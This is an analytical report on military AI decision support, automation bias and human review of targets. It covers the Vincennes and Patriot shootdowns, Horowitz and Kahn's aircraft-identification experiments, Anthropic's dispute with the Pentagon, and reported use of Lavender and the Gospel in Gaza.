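On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

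### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies have also tried to set limits. Anthropic, whose language model Claude the military used in Maven, asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military use of a supplier's products.

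Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version, made under a separate law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other version by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

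The White House had already made the government's position general policy. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system that US forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many see this clause as a response to the Anthropic case.

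The government reasonably argues that elected officials and commanders, who answer for a war, should decide how to fight it. A unit under attack can't wait while a supplier interprets its terms of service. But the supplier may know better than the buyer where a model fails, and a contract can impose a limit that Congress has not yet passed. If the Pentagon accepts only terms that permit any lawful use, the only limits left are the law and the Pentagon's own policies, including Directive 3000.09, which largely leaves out decision support.

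Anthropic's two conditions also left it out. Neither would have stopped Claude from helping an officer choose targets, as long as the officer made the final decision. If the company had won, that officer would still have had no more time to check the targets.

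## Two air-defense errors: Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns

Officers with very little time to check a target can make fatal errors by trusting a machine too much or by using it too little. In 2003 a US Patriot missile crew in Kuwait shot down a British jet that their computer had labelled an enemy missile. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending towards them, although the ship's radar showed it climbing. An order to trust the machine less would not have saved the airliner, though it might have prevented the Patriot crew's error.

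### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The flight left at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. The Iranian air force also used the airport and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. US intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The main official account of what followed is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, compared the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's system for tracking aircraft and controlling missiles.

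Aegis detected the airliner almost at once, 47 nautical miles (87 km) away. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran. At about 10:20 another operator announced an F-14 after using an identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which queries an aircraft's transponder by radio and receives a code in reply. The operator had seen code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 was sending only 6760, the code the control tower had assigned it in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use.

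Fogarty concluded that the operator had attributed another aircraft's reply to the airliner. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen, but the IFF device kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas because its range setting did not follow the selected aircraft automatically. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, but nobody could confirm which aircraft it was.

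At 10:21 the ship's crew told the regional naval commander they would fire on the aircraft at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed, provided they warned the aircraft first. One officer in the control room said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the crew had detected no radar signals from the aircraft that would confirm an attack. Meanwhile one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

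When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds later, at 10:24:05. Two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

| | Aegis recordings | The ship's report that day |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rising steadily to 13,500 feet | 7,800 feet and descending |
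| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100; Mode III, code 6675 |
| Type of aircraft | Not measured | F-14 |

Fogarty traced one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet to the falling wreckage, which passed that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit. The crew's version reached the public first. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially described a plane diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

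### Had Aegis identified an airliner?

The Navy's inquiry does not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry's report that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was "still a matter for human judgment".

Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude, speed and transponder code correctly. A person could have inferred from its steady climb inside an air corridor that it was probably an airliner. The Mode III code proved little by itself, because Iranian military aircraft also used that mode. The large screens showed the identity that the crew had entered. An operator had wrongly tagged the aircraft as an F-14, so anyone who checked its identity there saw that error. The screens could not show live altitude, which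 appeared only among the figures on individual consoles.

The crew therefore had no correct recommendation to reject, so this was not a clear case of algorithm aversion. They acted on spoken reports without checking them against the figures. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had a console directly in front of him but later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The crew also trusted one machine reading too much. The Mode II code appeared only briefly, and when the petty officer queried the aircraft again, only a Mode III reply came back, but the F-14 label stayed in place.

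The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, said the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still closing on the ship and ignoring warnings. But Fogarty also called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Even if Crowe is right that Rogers would have fired anyway, a correct report would have given Rogers a reason to doubt the F-14 label.

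### A British jet labelled as a missile

Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war were there to shoot down ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw what their system showed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They fired and hit the Tornado, killing both airmen.

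The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were so broad that the Tornado's ordinary descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

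The battery sent an encrypted Mode 4 query, and the Tornado did not answer. Its transponder had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit instruments might not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded its codes. A power failure might have disabled Mode 1 as well, but the board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

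The board described the battery as operating autonomously, meaning that the crew were working apart from their headquarters. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched the missile themselves. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Their instructors had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising general types of threat, but not spotting false alarms.

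In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary. The full report is classified, and the public summary does not say how long that crew had to decide or which firing mode they were using.

The board blamed three general weaknesses. Mode 4 identification "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and other air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was also largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and the board wanted operators to have more control. SpaceNews described this third weakness as too much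 autonomy for Patriot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings.

### Time, independent information and the power to refuse

Rogers knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and he had less than a minute once the aircraft came close. He had no time to investigate, but his adviser could have read the altitude on the console twice and seen that it was rising. The Patriot crew had no comparable reading to check. Their best option was to wait, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile.

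The *Vincennes* had better independent information than the Patriot battery but used little of it. The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same airliner. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it wasn't heading for his ship. Two of his crew recognised it as a regular passenger flight and later recalled telling a senior officer, who did not remember hearing this. None of this reached Rogers. The regional commander who approved the engagement had no usable live data link, so he could not catch the error. Three other people on the *Vincennes* supported the report of a descent, but Crowe could not establish that they had reached that conclusion independently.

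Both crews also took silence as a sign of hostility. US ships sent nine warnings to Flight 655. The *Vincennes* sent five on a military frequency, where the Navy had told its ships not to expect answers from airliners. The *Vincennes* sent three more, and the *Sides* sent the last one, on the civilian distress frequency, which the pilot was probably too busy to monitor during the climb. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

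In Iraq, an object's failure to answer an identification query was weak evidence that it was an enemy missile, because enemy missiles were so rare. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. Suppose that this ratio gives the odds for any unknown object, that friendly aircraft fail to answer one query in 50 (an invented figure), and that missiles never answer. Silence then multiplies the odds that the object is a missile by 50, from 1:4,000 to 1:80. To make the odds even, the object's flight profile would have to be 80 times as common among missiles as among silent friendly aircraft. Criteria that also fit a jet coming in to land are unlikely to be that selective.

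Rogers could have refused to fire, and had already held fire once, at 20 miles. The Patriot crew could also have held their fire. But in both cases the people deciding believed they were the target, and a mistaken refusal could have killed them. Rogers also had to consider the frigate *Stark*, which an Iraqi aircraft had attacked by mistake the year before. Under US orders in the Gulf, the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". The officer who suggested that the aircraft might be commercial had no way to make anyone stop and check.

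### Why "trust the machine less" is poor advice

An order to trust Patriot's computer less would probably have helped the Tornado, but it might also have let a real missile through. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths.

The same order could have done harm on the *Vincennes*. The crew were already neglecting the altitude figures, and a general warning about computers would have given them another reason to do so. They needed to distrust the brief Mode II reading and believe the altitude figures. A useful instruction therefore has to specify which output is unreliable and when.

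The *Vincennes* incident also weakens the argument that more human control is enough. People on the ship controlled every important step, and they still passed a false report to the captain. More control would have helped the Patriot crew mainly if it had come with better information and practice at spotting false alarms.

Much of the fault lay in procedure and training. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and left a less experienced one in charge of the air-warfare team. The trusted officer also had to handle radio reports to the regional commander. Crist concluded that this arrangement removed a double check. In an exercise two months earlier, the crew had identified hostile aircraft mainly by Mode 4, an encrypted military signal that airliners do not send. Fogarty judged the crew adequately trained, but recommended exercises in which some targets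 behave like airliners. He also wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF device follow the selected aircraft.

The British recommendations after the Tornado shootdown included an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Investigators found that the *Vincennes* and Patriot crews had both followed their rules of engagement, so stricter obedience to those rules would not have prevented either shootdown. Nobody faced disciplinary action after the *Vincennes* inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

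### Lessons for target lists

Staff choosing buildings from a list can inherit a wrong label, much as Rogers did. The F-14 label remained after the signal behind it was gone, and a database entry can still list a building as a barracks after the soldiers have left. Missing information can also mislead staff. They rely partly on the no-strike list to identify protected buildings, so a clinic that nobody has added to it can be mistaken for a target, as the Tornado with its dead transponder was. Training for list-based targeting should also include false targets, because people who only practise on real ones don't learn to recognise a mistake.

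Self-defence is a much weaker excuse when officers are reviewing a list of targets. A building on the list rarely poses an immediate threat to the officer reviewing it, so a delay usually does less harm. But a headquarters can create the same hurry by demanding more targets. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would give a cell of 20 about as little time per decision as the Patriot crew had.

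Waiting also helps less when the target is a building. An aircraft keeps moving, so another 20 seconds of radar data can show that it is climbing or turning towards its base. Waiting does not expose a wrong database entry about a building unless someone requests a new picture or asks a person who knows the place. People also discover air-defence errors sooner. The US command in the Gulf learned that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai on the same day its ship reported shooting down an F-14, but no similar report would reveal that a building had been wrongly chosen.

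## Experiments on automation bias in target identification

People rarely learn which of a targeting system's recommendations were wrong, so they can't say how often officers approved bad ones. In an experiment, researchers decide in advance which advice will be wrong and count how often people follow it. Horowitz and Kahn did this using an aircraft identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, and Kahn and colleagues repeated the test with cadets at West Point. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians. This result is encouraging for human review, but participants in both experiments judged the aircraft before seeing the advice, whereas targeting staff often start from the software's proposal.

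### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran their survey in 2022 and published the results in 2024. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. Their guide listed the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail as features to check. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.

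Participants then saw ten more pictures, with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft covered. In the first five, they could still see enough to work out the answer. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden.

After each answer, participants received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. One version in nine gave no advice, so the first answer was final. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

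With only two possible answers, such advice is no more accurate than a coin toss. The "extensively tested" AI was wrong as often as the one still in testing. Participants did not know this, and they got no feedback after the practice rounds. The experiment therefore measured how much people trust an adviser when they have a description of it but no record of its results.

### A little knowledge of AI

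Horowitz and Kahn expected that people with no background in AI would be wary of it, that people with a little would think they understood it and rely on it too much, and that people with a lot would know when to question it. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overrate their understanding.

To test this, they scored each person's familiarity with AI (mainly what the person had heard, read or studied), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and use of AI applications). They then estimated how likely people were to change their answer after advice from the AI.

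| Background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The results fit the expected curve, but few respondents were at its far end. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 on a combined scale from 0 to 1. The drop to 16% is therefore an estimate for a group that included very few respondents.

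The curve also compares different people at one moment, so it does not show that a little learning makes anyone more prone to automation bias. If a little learning did have this effect, the Army's eight-hour Maven course might teach wary operators just enough to bring them to the top of the curve.

A changed answer isn't always a sign of automation bias, because a person may be correcting a mistake after good advice. A better measure of judgment is the share of changes that went from wrong to right rather than from right to wrong. Among people who had done badly during practice, this share rose from about 50% for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70% for those with the most. A group that guessed and then followed the advice blindly would have scored about 50%, so people with more background seem to have told good advice from bad.

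Skill at the task also mattered. People who got all five practice pictures wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those who got all five right. Describing the AI as extensively tested also made people more likely to follow it, but mainly those who already trusted AI more than most.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations to take the same test, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They counted a change from a right answer to a wrong one as automation bias only if the advice came from the AI and the round was one of the easier ones, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

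The cadets made this error in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These figures understate the problem because the advice was right in about half of those trials, so nobody could make the error in them. In a regression on only the trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Because the cadets made so few errors, their true rate when the advice is wrong could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

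It does not follow that the cadets would catch the other 92 wrong proposals. Someone who has already misidentified the aircraft and then receives wrong advice sees only agreement, keeps the wrong answer and does not count as biased. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, the 100 wrong proposals would divide like this:

| Cadet's first answer | What happens next | Proposals |
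|---|---|---|
| Right | Keeps it and catches the error | 69 |
| Right | Follows the wrong advice | 8 |
| Wrong | Sees the advice agree and keeps it | 23 |

So 31 of the 100 errors would get through, but only 8 of them count as automation bias. Training the cadets to resist the software could remove at most those 8. Preventing most of the rest would require better pictures or more practice at recognising aircraft.

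The figures for algorithm aversion also need careful interpretation. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. For the cadets that is 229 trials, or almost nine in ten of the roughly 258 in which the advice was right. A share that high makes sense only if it includes trials in which the cadet's first answer was already right. If 77% of the cadets' first answers were right, about 59 of those 258 trials called for a correction, and the cadets accepted it in about 29. They would then have accepted half of the corrections they needed and only a tenth of the changes that would have misled them, which is much better judgment than the 44.4% figure suggests. Kahn and colleagues caution that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

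### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did and had less confidence in its accuracy. Among civilians, those who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed led by 7 points.

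The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advice came from a source described as well tested as when it came from one described as still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A test record is normally a good reason to trust a tool, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which a supplier can also make about a poor product.

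The regression gives little direct support to the idea that knowledge of AI explains the difference between cadets and civilians. Being at West Point predicted fewer errors, but a person's background in AI, trust in AI and practice score did not. The model included only a linear effect for each of these three measures, so it could have missed a curved relationship like the one in the first survey. The groups also differed in other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians, and the civilians came from nine countries.

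The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became everyday tools in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft from three features was no easier in 2025 than in 2022, and that the average person still knows little about AI. This reply addresses changes in skill better than changes in attitude. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a fact may be less willing to give up a correct answer when an AI disagrees, whether or not they have a military education.

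### From the survey to the targeting cell

Committing to an answer before seeing the software's label probably protects people from automation bias, because they then notice when the software disagrees. Neither aircraft experiment can show how large this effect is, because no group saw the label first. To measure it, researchers would have to show half the participants the label before the picture.

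Judging a target before seeing the AI's advice does not fully protect against automation bias, though. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their own identifications when a robot disagreed with them at random. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and people trusted the most humanlike version only slightly more than the least humanlike one.

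*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes a 2024 Australian experiment in which Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 trainee officers the role of a gunner protecting a patrol from a distance. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with either a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had on-screen labels like those of recognition software, either correct or incorrect, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

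This is evidence against automation bias, but by ignoring the labels the trainees also missed chances to avoid mistakes. In one series of clips, the stranger held either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, the trainees were right about 93% of the time in the clearer version when the object was a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. A correct label did not noticeably reduce the number of these shootings. Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that labels could be wrong, and suspect that some then disregarded them. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

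The decisions in these experiments could not kill anyone, and the cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points for finishing the survey, whether their answers were right or wrong. Real stakes might make people look more carefully, but they might also make people more willing to share the blame with a machine, and the fear of letting a real launcher escape would push them towards approval. Students also have no experience of a superior waiting for an answer, or of the twelfth hour of a shift.

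The aircraft experiments did not measure omission errors. Participants had to judge a picture in every trial, so they could not overlook an aircraft because the software had not flagged it. A targeting officer who sees only the images that the software has marked can make this error.

### Accurate software and complacent reviewers

Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that consistently accurate aids lead to more automation-bias errors. A targeting cell would soon stop using a tool that gave wrong advice half the time, but a reviewer who has seen 300 correct labels in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

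More accurate software usually still leads to fewer mistakes, even if the reviewer becomes less careful. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 200 proposals wrong and the reviewer catches 12 of these, so 8 get through. A new version gets only 10 wrong. If the reviewer relaxes and misses 6 of them, that is still an improvement, but if the reviewer misses 9, the outcome is worse than before. When the software's error rate halves, fewer mistakes get through as long as the reviewer's miss rate less than doubles, which in this example means rising from 40% to less than 80%.

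The greater danger comes when conditions change. A program may be right for months in clear weather and then fail in the first dust storm, when its users have had little practice at catching errors.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* summarises research finding that people trust an aid more when it is more accurate, which is reasonable. In one typical experiment, participants check items from a production line with a machine's help and learn after each decision whether the item was faulty, so they can adjust their trust as they go. Targeting staff, however, may never find out what was in a targeted building, and their trust may grow simply because nobody has reported a mistake.

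### What officers say they trust

Surveys of more senior officers also find caution about AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He asked them to imagine a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer read nine descriptions that varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision and degree of autonomy and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. He could estimate how much each feature affected trust on its own by comparing many random combinations.

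Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the systems were fully autonomous. Officers also trusted AI less when people operated it entirely by hand, so more human control did not always increase trust. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with the highest number lowering trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with none.

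These opinions about hypothetical systems may not predict what an officer does with a real recommendation. Lushenko (2023) had already warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. The two features that raised trust can also undermine each other. An officer may approve quickly because the software is accurate, while the commander accepts the software because an officer checks it.

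Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran a larger experiment on decisions to strike. They built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract of their study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but calls for caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

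The finding weakens the common assumption that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine. But participants who prefer human sources may still trust the system too much. Suppose 60% of participants approve a mistaken strike when an analyst recommends it, and 50% when software does. They are more wary of the software, but half of them still follow its mistaken recommendation. People in an experiment may also take more care than staff in a war, and press reports of targeting in Gaza describe much quicker approval.

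### Warnings, training and explanations

The simplest remedy is to warn people. The European Union's AI Act, which does not cover purely military systems, requires suppliers of high-risk AI to enable the people who oversee it to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the bias also stems from a system's design, people's motivation and the organisation around them. An analyst who knows about automation bias but must clear 50 targets an hour will still have to take most of them on trust. A general warning can also make people overcorrect, as it may have done with the Australian trainees.

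Training could be more specific and teach users when to defer to a machine, which is as useful as learning when to doubt it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that simply putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security". She thinks militaries are well placed to do better because they control how they test their systems and train their users. Her example is Navy F/A-18 pilots, who learn to keep their hands off the control stick during a carrier catapult launch because the flight computer performs better without their input.

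A catapult launch, however, is a narrow task that the Navy has repeated and measured many times, and a failure is obvious at once. Identifying a vehicle under netting is a broader task and is not easy to score. None of the experiments above tested training directly. To do that, researchers would have to give a randomly chosen half of the cadets a lesson that included wrong proposals, then compare how many errors each half caught.

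Explanations have had mixed results. In the Israeli experiment, more detailed information removed the gap between human and AI sources, and the abstract says it led to more thoughtful evaluation. Making people readier to accept recommendations helps if they had been rejecting good ones, but does harm when the recommendation is wrong. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made users evaluate the output critically and verify it independently.

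For an image analyst, independent verification could mean labelling the picture before seeing the software's label, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 proposals would take more than eight hours of work, which a cell that wants 1,000 decisions an hour would probably refuse. The cell could instead hide the software's label on a random tenth of the proposals, which analysts could label themselves in 50 minutes. This would keep them in practice, and when their labels disagreed with the software's, someone could find out which was right before the strike.

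## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In Gaza, Israeli officers used software to help choose real targets, and some later told journalists how little they had checked them. Israel began its campaign after Hamas-led groups attacked it on 7 October 2023. Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, according to Ben Daniel's essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), which accuses Israel of genocide. Nobody has published how many of these people died in strikes that software had proposed.

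### What the two programs do

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) reportedly proposes fixed targets such as buildings, while Lavender helps to build profiles of people, according to IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona. RUSI, a defence research institute in London, writes that a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts feeds the Gospel with drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data, and that the system produces targets much faster than analysts could. The Washington Post investigated both programs in December 2024. Summarizing its findings, The Jerusalem Post reports that image recognition let soldiers search years of satellite pictures for small changes that might mean Hamas had buried a rocket launcher, which cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

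Lavender marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. Fortune (2024) explains that it gives people a score from 1 to 100, and those with high scores become potential targets. Such a score is harder to check than a label on a vehicle. An analyst who doubts that a long shape is a launcher can look for a derrick in the picture, but membership of an armed group does not show in a photograph. The program has to infer it from data about a person's life, and a reviewer has to read that data to test the inference. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

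### How a score becomes a list

Somebody must choose a threshold before a score can put anyone on a list. Suppose a program scores 100,000 people, of whom 2,500 are fighters. The figures in this table are invented.

| Lowest score on the list | Names on the list | Fighters | Not fighters | Share of names that are wrong | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 1,600 |
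| 80 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 20% | 900 |
| 70 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 33% | 500 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 triples the list and multiplies the errors by ten, even though the program has not changed. Errors are most common among the last names added. Of the 1,000 people added between 80 and 70, 600 are not fighters. A commander who found the list 90% accurate at a threshold of 90 would be badly wrong to rely on that figure at 70.

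The threshold can also affect the number of errors more than human review does. With a threshold of 90 and no review, 100 people are wrongly on the list. Lowering the threshold to 70 and adding reviewers who catch half of the errors raises that number to 500. The reviewers would have to catch 90% of the errors to bring it back to 100.

### What officers said in 2024

For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with these tools during the war. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks the army relied on it almost completely. The army did not require officers to check thoroughly why Lavender had chosen a person, or to read the underlying intelligence, before adopting its lists. One officer said he usually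 spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers knew that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the marked men so that the air force could bomb them at home, often at night with their families.

Ynet reports that the 10% figure came from a military intelligence unit, which checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90% of them accurate, and that the army then approved the program for wide use. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants. But if the records used for the check wrongly listed a man as a militant, the check would have counted Lavender's mistake as accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that there was no indication of any process for correcting the model once it was in use.

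Checking that a target is male can reveal that a woman is carrying a phone the program has linked to her brother, but it doesn't catch the kind of error the officers described, in which the program flags a man with only a loose connection to Hamas.

A shortage of staff probably doesn't explain the 20-second reviews. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours, which 200 analysts could complete in a little over nine ten-hour shifts each. The analysts had other work, and new names kept arriving. Still, a military with hundreds of people producing targets could have done much more review if it had accepted a delay of a week or two.

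### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The IDF (2024) also published a paper, updated in October 2026, that presents Lavender and the Gospel as part of an effort to make operations more precise.

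Some of this is compatible with the officers' account. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the military insisted AI had never independently selected targets. The officers described people who approved AI's selections after a glance, and did not claim that it had selected targets independently. Similarly, a directive requiring an independent examination is evidence of what analysts were supposed to do, but a busy unit may not follow it. The law blog Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

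The accounts contradict each other on two points. The military denies that Lavender predicts who is a militant and that officers could skip the independent check. Publishing the program's output for a few cases, along with the orders in force in October 2023, would do much to settle both.

### Was it really 20 seconds?

The Washington Post's investigation described a fuller process, in which an analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank". An Israeli intelligence official told the newspaper that the tools do not make decisions autonomously, and the military said they had "minimized collateral damage", according to The Jerusalem Post.

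Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's article in a footnote to their West Point study, where they conclude that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They say the controversy is beyond the scope of their paper, so their conclusion is a judgment about other people's reporting rather than their own finding.

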